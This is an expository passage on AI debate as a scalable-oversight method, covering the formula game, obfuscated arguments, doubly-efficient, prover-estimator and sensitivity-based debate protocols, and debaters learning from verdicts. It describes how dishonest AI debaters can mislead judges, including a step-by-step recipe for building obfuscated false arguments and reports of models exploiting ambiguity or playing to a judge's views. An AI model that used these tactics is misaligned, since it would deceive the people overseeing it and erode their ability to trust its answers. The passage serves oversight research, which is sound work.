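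Irving and colleagues considered several repairs. Fixing the random choices in advance as part of the question would make the process deterministic, but they doubted that practical systems could learn the resulting game, especially if small differences soon have large effects. Bob could also point to a statistic that looks wrong, such as the share of heads, but they didn't expect a suitable statistic to exist in every case. Or he could present another plausible run that suggests a different answer, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a fair sample. They left the problem open in 2018. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols that allow random steps, under additional assumptions.

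### 5. One refuted point is fatal

Like an AND of clauses, a mathematical proof fails if any part is false. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, which a judge may be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. Alice can't reject one earlier step after another, because she has committed to where the first error is.

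The rule gives the wrong result when many weak pieces of evidence together support a claim. By the late 1950s, studies of patients, long-term studies of smokers and rising death rates all pointed to cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher attacked individual findings, noting for example that the lung cancer patients in one large study reported inhaling less often than the other patients. He was right about that finding, and under the rule, one unexplained finding would have been enough for him to win the argument.

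One can find out which kind of argument one has by crossing out each item in turn and checking whether the conclusion still stands. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers support it. If 50 out of 99 papers do, a single bad paper reverses the result. If 66 do, the claim survives the loss of any 16. Li and colleagues built a debate protocol around this difference.

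Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. But people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. When pieces of evidence add up to a total, one debater can state the total and the other can challenge any part of it. They can check the average of a million numbers in about 20 rounds by halving the set each time.

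Correlated evidence is harder to combine than independent evidence. Ten studies that share a flaw may provide little more evidence than one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that results from AI systems with the same weights and training data may be more correlated than results from different people. According to the accompanying post, existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

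### 6. The question has an answer

Every QBF is true or false before play begins, even if its truth value is hard to compute. Some questions in real arguments have no answer until someone makes them more precise, and the answers to others depend on what one values.

In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because an import tax applied only to vegetables. Botany supported the importer, and ordinary usage supported the customs collector. The court chose ordinary usage, which settled the tax but added no new knowledge about tomatoes.

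One sign of such a question is that informed, honest people can build a good case for either side. While preparing dishonest arguments for their physics problems, Barnes and colleagues found that several questions left something open and that the supposedly wrong answer was reasonable. Six of the 12 mistaken verdicts on general-knowledge questions involved ambiguous questions, where the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading.

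On questions of opinion, debaters may argue for what the judge already thinks. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) let language models choose which side to defend before judges with assigned personas. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, even when their own earlier answers had favoured the other side.

One repair is to rewrite the question until it has only one right answer, but the new question may not be the one people cared about. Another is to allow "these can't be compared" as an answer that the opponent may challenge. If Alice says Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's view, no advantage of Alaska offsets. The result then depends on the traveller's priorities, which the debate can't supply.

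### 7. The judge applies the right test

The debate theorem picks a judge to suit each problem, whereas a human judge comes first, along with whatever that person believes.

In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door from the other two and offers a switch. She wrote correctly that switching wins two times out of three. About 10,000 readers wrote to her, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates, and most said she was wrong. If these readers had been the jury in a debate, most of them would have disagreed with the debater defending the right answer before the debate began.

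A judge shows bias when its verdicts follow its earlier beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 judges to hold true or false beliefs about a topic. After a debate, the judges with true beliefs became slightly more accurate, while the accuracy of those with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

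Theorists often represent the judge as an oracle, which answers any question in one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent human judgement, search results and sensor readings. The right answer to a hard question is then the output of a fixed set of instructions that may consult the oracle many times. For example, a contract might count as acceptable if a person would approve each of its 10,000 sentences. If one is bad, Bob can point to it, and the person reads only that sentence. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states the general result that if an AI's computation can be judged correctly by consulting people at its various steps, debate can judge it with a fixed number of consultations, however long the computation is.

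The formula game works unchanged when the matrix contains calls to the oracle. The proof that the existential player has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true doesn't depend on how the matrix gets its value.

In the model, repeating a question can correct a judge's occasional slips but not a false belief, because a judge who holds one gives the same wrong answer every time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore explicitly assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people actually judge.

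*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for judges who are wrong on a small, unknown set of questions, say 1% of them. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may change the judge's answers to up to 1% of all questions however he likes. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument holds up whatever changes he makes.

It is hard to say what the 1% is a share of. Among a million ordinary questions, 1% is 10,000, and trained debaters might steer every dispute towards those. A reader of the post also noted that the questions that bear on any single dispute are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be able to replace every answer that matters.

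Juries are another repair. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that they help if the jurors' errors are largely uncorrelated, but can make matters worse if the jurors share a bias. Vos Savant's readers shared a bias. She asked schoolteachers to have their classes play the game and count the wins, which replaced a question that people get wrong with one that they get right, but many questions have no such substitute.

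### Argument as a network of attacks

Some formal models drop the assumption that every dispute has a true answer and a fixed list of moves. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and recording only which ones attack which. Take three arguments about an unpaid bill:

- A: The buyer has to pay, because she signed the contract.
- B: Her signature doesn't count, because she was 17.
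- C: She was 19, according to her passport.

Here C attacks B, and B attacks A. Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The set {A} is not admissible, because A does not attack B. The set {A, C} is admissible, so A is acceptable when C is included.

The same reasoning can be written as a dialogue. The proponent states A, the opponent replies with B, the proponent replies with C, and the opponent loses because he has no answer. If the passport is a forgery but nobody knows, A is still acceptable even though the buyer owes nothing. If someone later adds D, "the passport is forged", A stops being acceptable. Winning the dialogue shows that an argument withstands the objections raised so far, whereas having a winning strategy in the formula game shows that the formula is true. Hintikka and Lorenzen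 also disagreed about what a win should establish.

Attacks can also run in both directions. If one witness says that the light was red and another says it was green, each statement on its own forms an admissible set. Whether either statement is accepted depends on the standard used. A lenient standard accepts any argument that belongs to at least one admissible set, so it accepts both statements. A strict standard accepts only arguments that belong to every maximal admissible set, meaning one that is not contained in a larger admissible set, so it accepts neither. A cautious standard starts with the unattacked arguments, adds those that they defend, and repeats this until there are no more to add. It also leaves the colour of the light undecided.

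| What the dispute has to decide | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| whether the cautious standard accepts the argument | polynomial time |
| whether the lenient standard accepts it | NP-complete |
| whether the strict standard accepts it | Π₂-complete |
| whether its defender can win if nobody may repeat an argument | PSPACE-complete |

Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres proved the result for the lenient standard in 1996, and Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved the result for the strict standard in 2002. Both results match the table of debates by length. The lenient standard needs only one statement, because the proponent can name an admissible set and the judge can check it. The strict standard needs two, since the opponent names an admissible set and the proponent then has to extend it to an admissible set that contains the disputed argument.

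The last row is generalized Geography, with arguments as nodes and each move going from an argument to one that attacks it. Geography's ban on repetition doesn't match any of the three standards. In the dispute between the witnesses, whoever speaks first loses, even though the lenient standard accepts the first speaker's statement. The rules of a dialogue game therefore have to fit the kind of acceptance the game is meant to test.

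In 2003, Dunne and Bench-Capon also studied how long such dialogues have to be when each player answers the most recent argument and may return to an earlier point when stuck. They showed that some of these disputes need exponentially many moves, so a dialogue may be impractical even when its rules are right.

Dung's model handles new considerations and unresolved questions better than the formula game does. But it cannot add up weak evidence, because an attack either succeeds or fails. Someone also has to decide whether one argument really attacks another, which brings back the problems of shifting meanings and unreliable judges.

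### Why an inexact model can still be useful

Few real arguments meet all seven conditions, but a model can be useful without matching its subject exactly. Engineers, for example, calculate with frictionless surfaces and then allow for friction. Irving and colleagues likewise offer their complexity results only as analogies.

The work of Barnes and colleagues shows how the model can help in practice. In the formula game, an opponent who plays well can always reach a false clause if the formula is false. Barnes and colleagues looked for the same property in their debates and found that dishonest debaters could often evade questions and draw attention away from the weak step. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. They tried stricter formats, traced the remaining failures to ambiguity, and designed cross-examination to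 deal with it.

This defence supports using the formula game to design debates and diagnose their failures. It gives less support for trusting the winner of a debate that only nearly meets the conditions, because one ambiguous word can reverse a verdict, whereas a little friction slows a sliding block only slightly. Real arguments match the game most closely where words have exact definitions and every step can be checked. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they tested it on physics puzzles that called for less formal reasoning.

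## When the honest side cannot find its winning strategy

The debate theorem guarantees that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but finding the moves can take more time than anyone has. The wrong side can therefore win an argument that meets every condition of the formula game.

### Strategies too long to write down

A winning strategy for the Existential player consists of Skolem functions, one for each of her variables. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) likewise describes the Universal player's strategy on a false formula as a set of functions that refutes it. The truth table of such a function can be far too long to write down, but a circuit that computes it may be very small. In the true formula with three variables, the function for x₃ is ¬x₂, which needs a single NOT gate.

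If every true formula had a strategy made of polynomial-size circuits, PSPACE would equal Σ₂, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and Luu (2023), in *A Critique of Sopin's "PH = PSPACE"*, prove this in reply to a claimed proof that all of PSPACE lies in the hierarchy's fourth level. The claimed proof replaced existential variables with functions but put no limit on their size. With such a limit, one could decide any QBF as follows:

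1. Guess a circuit for each existential variable. The circuits are short, so this takes one block of ∃ quantifiers.
2. Consider every setting of the universal variables, which takes one block of ∀ quantifiers.
3. For each setting, compute the existential variables from the circuits and evaluate the matrix, which takes polynomial time.

The formula is true exactly when some guess passes for every setting, so any QBF would become a question of the form ∃∀, however often its quantifiers alternate. Because TQBF is PSPACE-complete, every other problem in PSPACE could then be put in this form too.

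If every true formula had a short winning strategy, PSPACE would equal the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers don't believe that PSPACE is so small, so they should also expect some true formulas to have no short winning strategy. Nobody has proved that such formulas exist, and a proof would show that P differs from PSPACE. If the two were equal, a small circuit could find the best move in any position, and every true formula would have a short strategy.

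The length might come from formulas like the one saying that for every x there is a bit b that is true exactly when x encodes a true QBF. Whether x encodes a true QBF is a PSPACE question, so the whole statement can be written as a QBF of polynomial length. It is true because every x has a correct b, but a circuit that computes b from x would have to decide every QBF of a given length.

The honest side can have trouble finding its winning strategy even when each player moves only once. Suppose the Universal player chooses which clauses a 3-SAT formula contains, and the Existential player then tries to satisfy it. A polynomial-size circuit that finds a satisfying assignment whenever there is one would solve 3-SAT. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) shows that small circuits of this kind exist for all Boolean formulas exactly when SAT has polynomial-size circuits. If SAT does have them,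 the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, by a theorem of Karp and Lipton.

A debater can therefore be right but have no feasible way to give the judge a complete strategy. To win a single debate, the debater only has to answer the moves the opponent actually makes. But choosing each answer requires working out which positions are winning, and that is as hard as answering the original question.

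### Flaws that neither side can locate

The honest side may be unable to find even a short winning strategy. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob knows that it isn't. If it were, then by Fermat's little theorem dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, but about 20 multiplications show that the remainder is 2,274. This test proves that 8,051 has smaller factors but doesn't identify any of them.

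Alice argues that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. If both claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, because a number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Bob must choose one claim to dispute, and Alice then splits that range in two. They repeat this until a single candidate is left, after at most seven rounds, and the judge tests it by division. Bob wins only if that candidate is 83, since 8,051 = 83 × 97.

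Bob can find 83 by trying the candidates himself. But suppose the number is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The test for primality is still quick, but there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, and no known method finds a factor in feasible time. Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false but can only guess which. If he guesses in every round, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 2¹⁰²⁴. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can play without knowing.

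Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). The debate theorem doesn't exclude it, because Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would factor the number and choose the right half every time. His strategy is short, because it consists of knowing one factor, but a Bob with limited computing power cannot find it.

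Barnes and Christiano don't think that the factoring example would fool a judge. Bob could explain that a mistake in his short test would be easy to find, whereas a factor is hard to find. Alice's failure to point to a mistake would then count against her, while his would not count against him. They were more worried about ordinary questions. They had been studying physics problems, including the one about the iceberg, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of them. Their recipe goes roughly like this:

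1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat with further claims.

If the answer is wrong, the debater soon accumulates false but plausible claims and can easily derive a false conclusion from them.

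The judge cannot reject every long argument in which critics find no specific error, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees. With less than half of a tree expanded, it had around 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom to favour the honest side. A dishonest critic can claim that such a tree must contain a mistake somewhere.

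Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are right or that exactly one is wrong. Checking ten steps at random and finding no mistake raises the chance that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, if there is one, the judge would have to check 950 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge with that much time could check the whole argument without a debate.

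They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. Polynomial-time debaters would let the judge solve only problems in MA, a class far smaller than PSPACE, in which every "yes" answer has a written proof that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the search for a flaw by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob goes through the steps and picks one, and the judge checks only that step. To argue that 8,051 is prime, Alice would have to list the result of dividing it by each of 88 candidates, and Bob would point to the line for 83. To argue the same of RSA-2048, she would need about 2¹⁰²⁴ lines, so she couldn't make the argument.

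If the written argument has T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed. The protocol also works when Alice must first come up with a solution or plan, provided she can write out a justification that careful human analysis could check.

People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of its methods and estimates that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

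The number of raters doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it can be very large. It depends on K, which measures how far the final answer can shift when the probabilities of the individual judgements shift slightly. The published protocol calls for 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of a disputed judgement, which is roughly 20 million even if K is only about 1. A more careful analysis might reduce the constants, but the growth with K² is a bigger obstacle. If 1,000 judgements all have to come out right, K can be about 1,000, which makes the number a million times larger.

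The protocol's main limitation is that someone has to write out the full argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps that no person can judge, while the version that people can judge is enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the hypothetical example of an argument as long as all of the system's training text.

Expanding only the step that Bob disputes would save Alice writing but bring the obfuscated arguments back. If her reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can fill her 1,000 steps with answers to questions that neither debater can settle, so Bob again has to guess which step to dispute.

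The post suggests letting Bob expose Alice with a question whose answer he has planted. For example, he could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she says it doesn't, he can show that she claims to know things she cannot know. This works only if he can produce questions that look like the original one. In some problems, such as Bitcoin mining puzzles, nobody can plant a solution without doing the work of finding one.

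Another weakness, noticed by a reader of the post, is that the fresh copy can answer "I don't know". That answer is evidence against Alice only if the planted question is about as hard as hers. According to the reply, nobody has found a useful way to state this condition precisely.

### Estimating instead of searching

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob never has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

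Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ranges does, but not which, so he puts the chance that any given range is free of factors at 90%. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, her false claim earns her nothing, even though nobody has found the flaw.

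Bob also has to say how the ten answers are related. If they were independent, ten claims that each had a 90% probability would all be true about 35% of the time, but he knows that they cannot all be true. He therefore gives a probability to each of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers. This makes the protocol take a lot of computation. The proven bound on his work contains the factor q × 2³ᵠ for q claims, which is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten.

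The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice against a Bob who doubts everything. If her conclusion depends on 100 steps all being correct, he can reject it by lowering his estimate for each step by one percentage point. Each estimate is then so close to correct that she gains almost nothing by disputing it.

To prevent this, honest Alice's argument has to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each smaller claim has probability ε of being wrong. If the conclusion requires all of q claims to be true, ρ is q, because an error in any one of them changes the conclusion. An argument is more stable, meaning ρ is smaller, when its conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold without some of them.

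If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, her average reward is positive whatever Bob does. She loses if her claim is true but she has no stable argument for it. If she is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable.

These guarantees have several limits:

- They hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.
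- Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to settle hers first and then find the best reply.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to build him needs to know the true answers. As with strategy stealing in Hex, the proof doesn't produce the strategy.
- The conditions on Alice's arguments may fail only very rarely. With ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, the theorem promises right answers to more than 95% of questions if each condition fails on at most about 2.4 questions in a million.

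The theorem originally used an incorrect definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became coauthors in the paper's July 2026 revision.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol. As Li and colleagues describe it, Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but now says which of them are true. All sides agree in advance on a rule for combining her answers, such as majority, and she loses if the result doesn't match her original claim. Bob can then either show that her argument is too fragile, so that she loses, or pick one of her answers at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last answer.

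In their example, a majority of 99 papers decides whether a claim holds. Alice says that 66 papers support it, but in fact at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Without an opinion about any of the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of hitting a false answer.

If she claims only 50 papers, there may be just one false answer, and Bob's chance of hitting it is one in 50.

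| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False answers needed for a false majority | Bob's chance of hitting one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is what Li and colleagues call fractional block sensitivity. For a majority, it is one divided by Bob's chance. For other ways of combining answers, Bob gives each answer a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob uses weights that reach this minimum and picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers form one of these sets, so his chance of picking a false answer is at least one divided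 by the sensitivity.

The rules set a limit on sensitivity. With a limit of 4, Alice has to say that at least 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. If only 60 do, she is right but still loses unless she can find a more robust argument.

Now suppose that each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims, and that this continues for five levels. Checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ claims, about 9.5 billion. A debate catches a lie if Bob's random path reaches a false claim at the bottom, which happens with a probability of at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Running 3,070 debates therefore catches the lie with at least 95% probability, and each debate needs one human judgement.

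Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average, whatever the opponent does. The protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate. It is practical for 99 claims at a time, where the factor 2³ᵠ would be 2²⁹⁷.

The guarantee assumes that the human judgements are right. If a person misjudges one claim in a thousand, an honest Alice loses about three of the 3,070 debates, and a lying Alice may lose only about six. A single loss therefore doesn't prove that Alice lied, and even the totals are hard to tell apart.

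The protocol also stops Alice's argument about RSA-2048. If she divides the candidates into ten ranges, the sensitivity is 10, because a factor in any one of them overturns her claim, and she loses at once. If she splits the candidates in two each time, the sensitivity is 2 and she passes the check, but there are 1,024 levels, and catching her takes around 2¹⁰²⁴ debates. An honest argument that needs every step to be right has the same problem, although a short one is still manageable. Bob's test of 8,051 has about 20 steps, so halving them repeatedly takes five levels and around 2⁵, or 32, debates.

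### Why a better protocol is hard to find

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do much better on the same argument. The proof holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire argument tree. Whatever the judge and Bob examine, Alice could have put her false answers in the places they examine least. With 66 claimed papers, some set of 17 gets at most 17/66 of their attention. Repeating this at each of d levels gives a lower bound of about ρᵈ human answers, where ρ is the sensitivity.

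With a sensitivity of 4 at each of five levels, a judge who is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 answers. The protocol uses 3,070, about 3.3 times that minimum. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't violate the bound, because the bound includes the answers that Bob predicts for himself. The judge in that kind of debate asks a person about one step, but only after Bob has gone through all of them.

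As long as human judgement stays a black box, the theorem shows that cleverer debate rules can't get around fragile arguments, but it doesn't rule out finding a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Another possibility is to use known structure in human judgement, as the single-debater proofs do for exactly defined tasks, but it seems implausible that anyone could write down a person's judgement so exactly.

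Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. They want to do without the second debater because they doubt that the two systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. They prove that a judge can check a single system's claim with few human answers if the conclusion would hold even with errors in a small fraction of those answers. An earlier result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that some computations cannot be checked this way. When a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

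If an argument is robust enough, one system and a careful judge may suffice. A second debater helps more when the conclusion is fragile but someone can write out every step, as in doubly-efficient debate.

### Learning what the judge accepts

All these protocols assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem. In each round, Alice proposes an answer to a question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and they hear the verdict but are never told the right answer. The measure of success is how few wrong answers Alice proposes, not how many debates she wins.

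The two can differ widely. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice can support her answer with either of two arguments. If she uses the first, the judge sees the right answer whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the second, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob's reply supports.

Suppose Bob is trained to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. In the worst case Alice always uses the unbeatable argument and he loses every round, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with her. If she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens with probability one in four, she wins every round with a wrong answer. On average at least a quarter of all her answers are wrong, although she loses at most 1.5 rounds.

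Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds that Bob could have won. Bob then learns to disagree, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average over the entire training.

Better scoring doesn't always fix the problems with competition. In a second example, the debaters already know the answer to every question but one. For the questions they can answer, they don't know which argument will persuade the judge. Debaters who work together to learn the right answers make at most one mistake, while opponents who follow the improved scoring can still be wrong in half of all rounds, because the scoring also rewards winning the arguments.

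This result concerns debaters who sincerely want the right answer. The proposal of Irving and colleagues uses competition because developers can't assume that.

Wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts can cause on the order of a thousand mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong answers cause only about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A randomised method keeps the average number of mistakes below 16 × d × k, but the error rate in training can stay well above the judge's.

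### Arguments outside all the protocols

Some true conclusions have no argument that any of these protocols can accept with a reasonable amount of work. Many of them depend on a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters. Examples are a theorem whose proof takes thousands of pages of ordinary mathematical language, and the claim that a large program has no security holes. Such arguments are too fragile for the protocols that rely on stability. Doubly-efficient debate can handle them only if someone writes out every step in a form that a person can judge.

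Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of evidence. They say it is optimistic to hope that every relevant question falls into one of these two groups. A plan with 1,000 necessary steps, each of which needs human judgement, falls into neither.

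Close calls are also a problem, because such a debate cannot distinguish a narrowly true claim from a narrowly false one. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice can win only by finding different evidence. Li and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable, since people judge each paper imprecisely.

Other knowledge may not come in the form of an argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justifiably 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. An expert's confidence may come from having seen thousands of similar cases. A debater that has learned in this way can be right but have nothing to show the judge except its track record.

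The hardest problems in PSPACE remain out of reach too. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting exactly the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range, Bob says which half is wrong, and after n rounds the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. For n = 200 the debate is short and the judge's work is easy. But Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.
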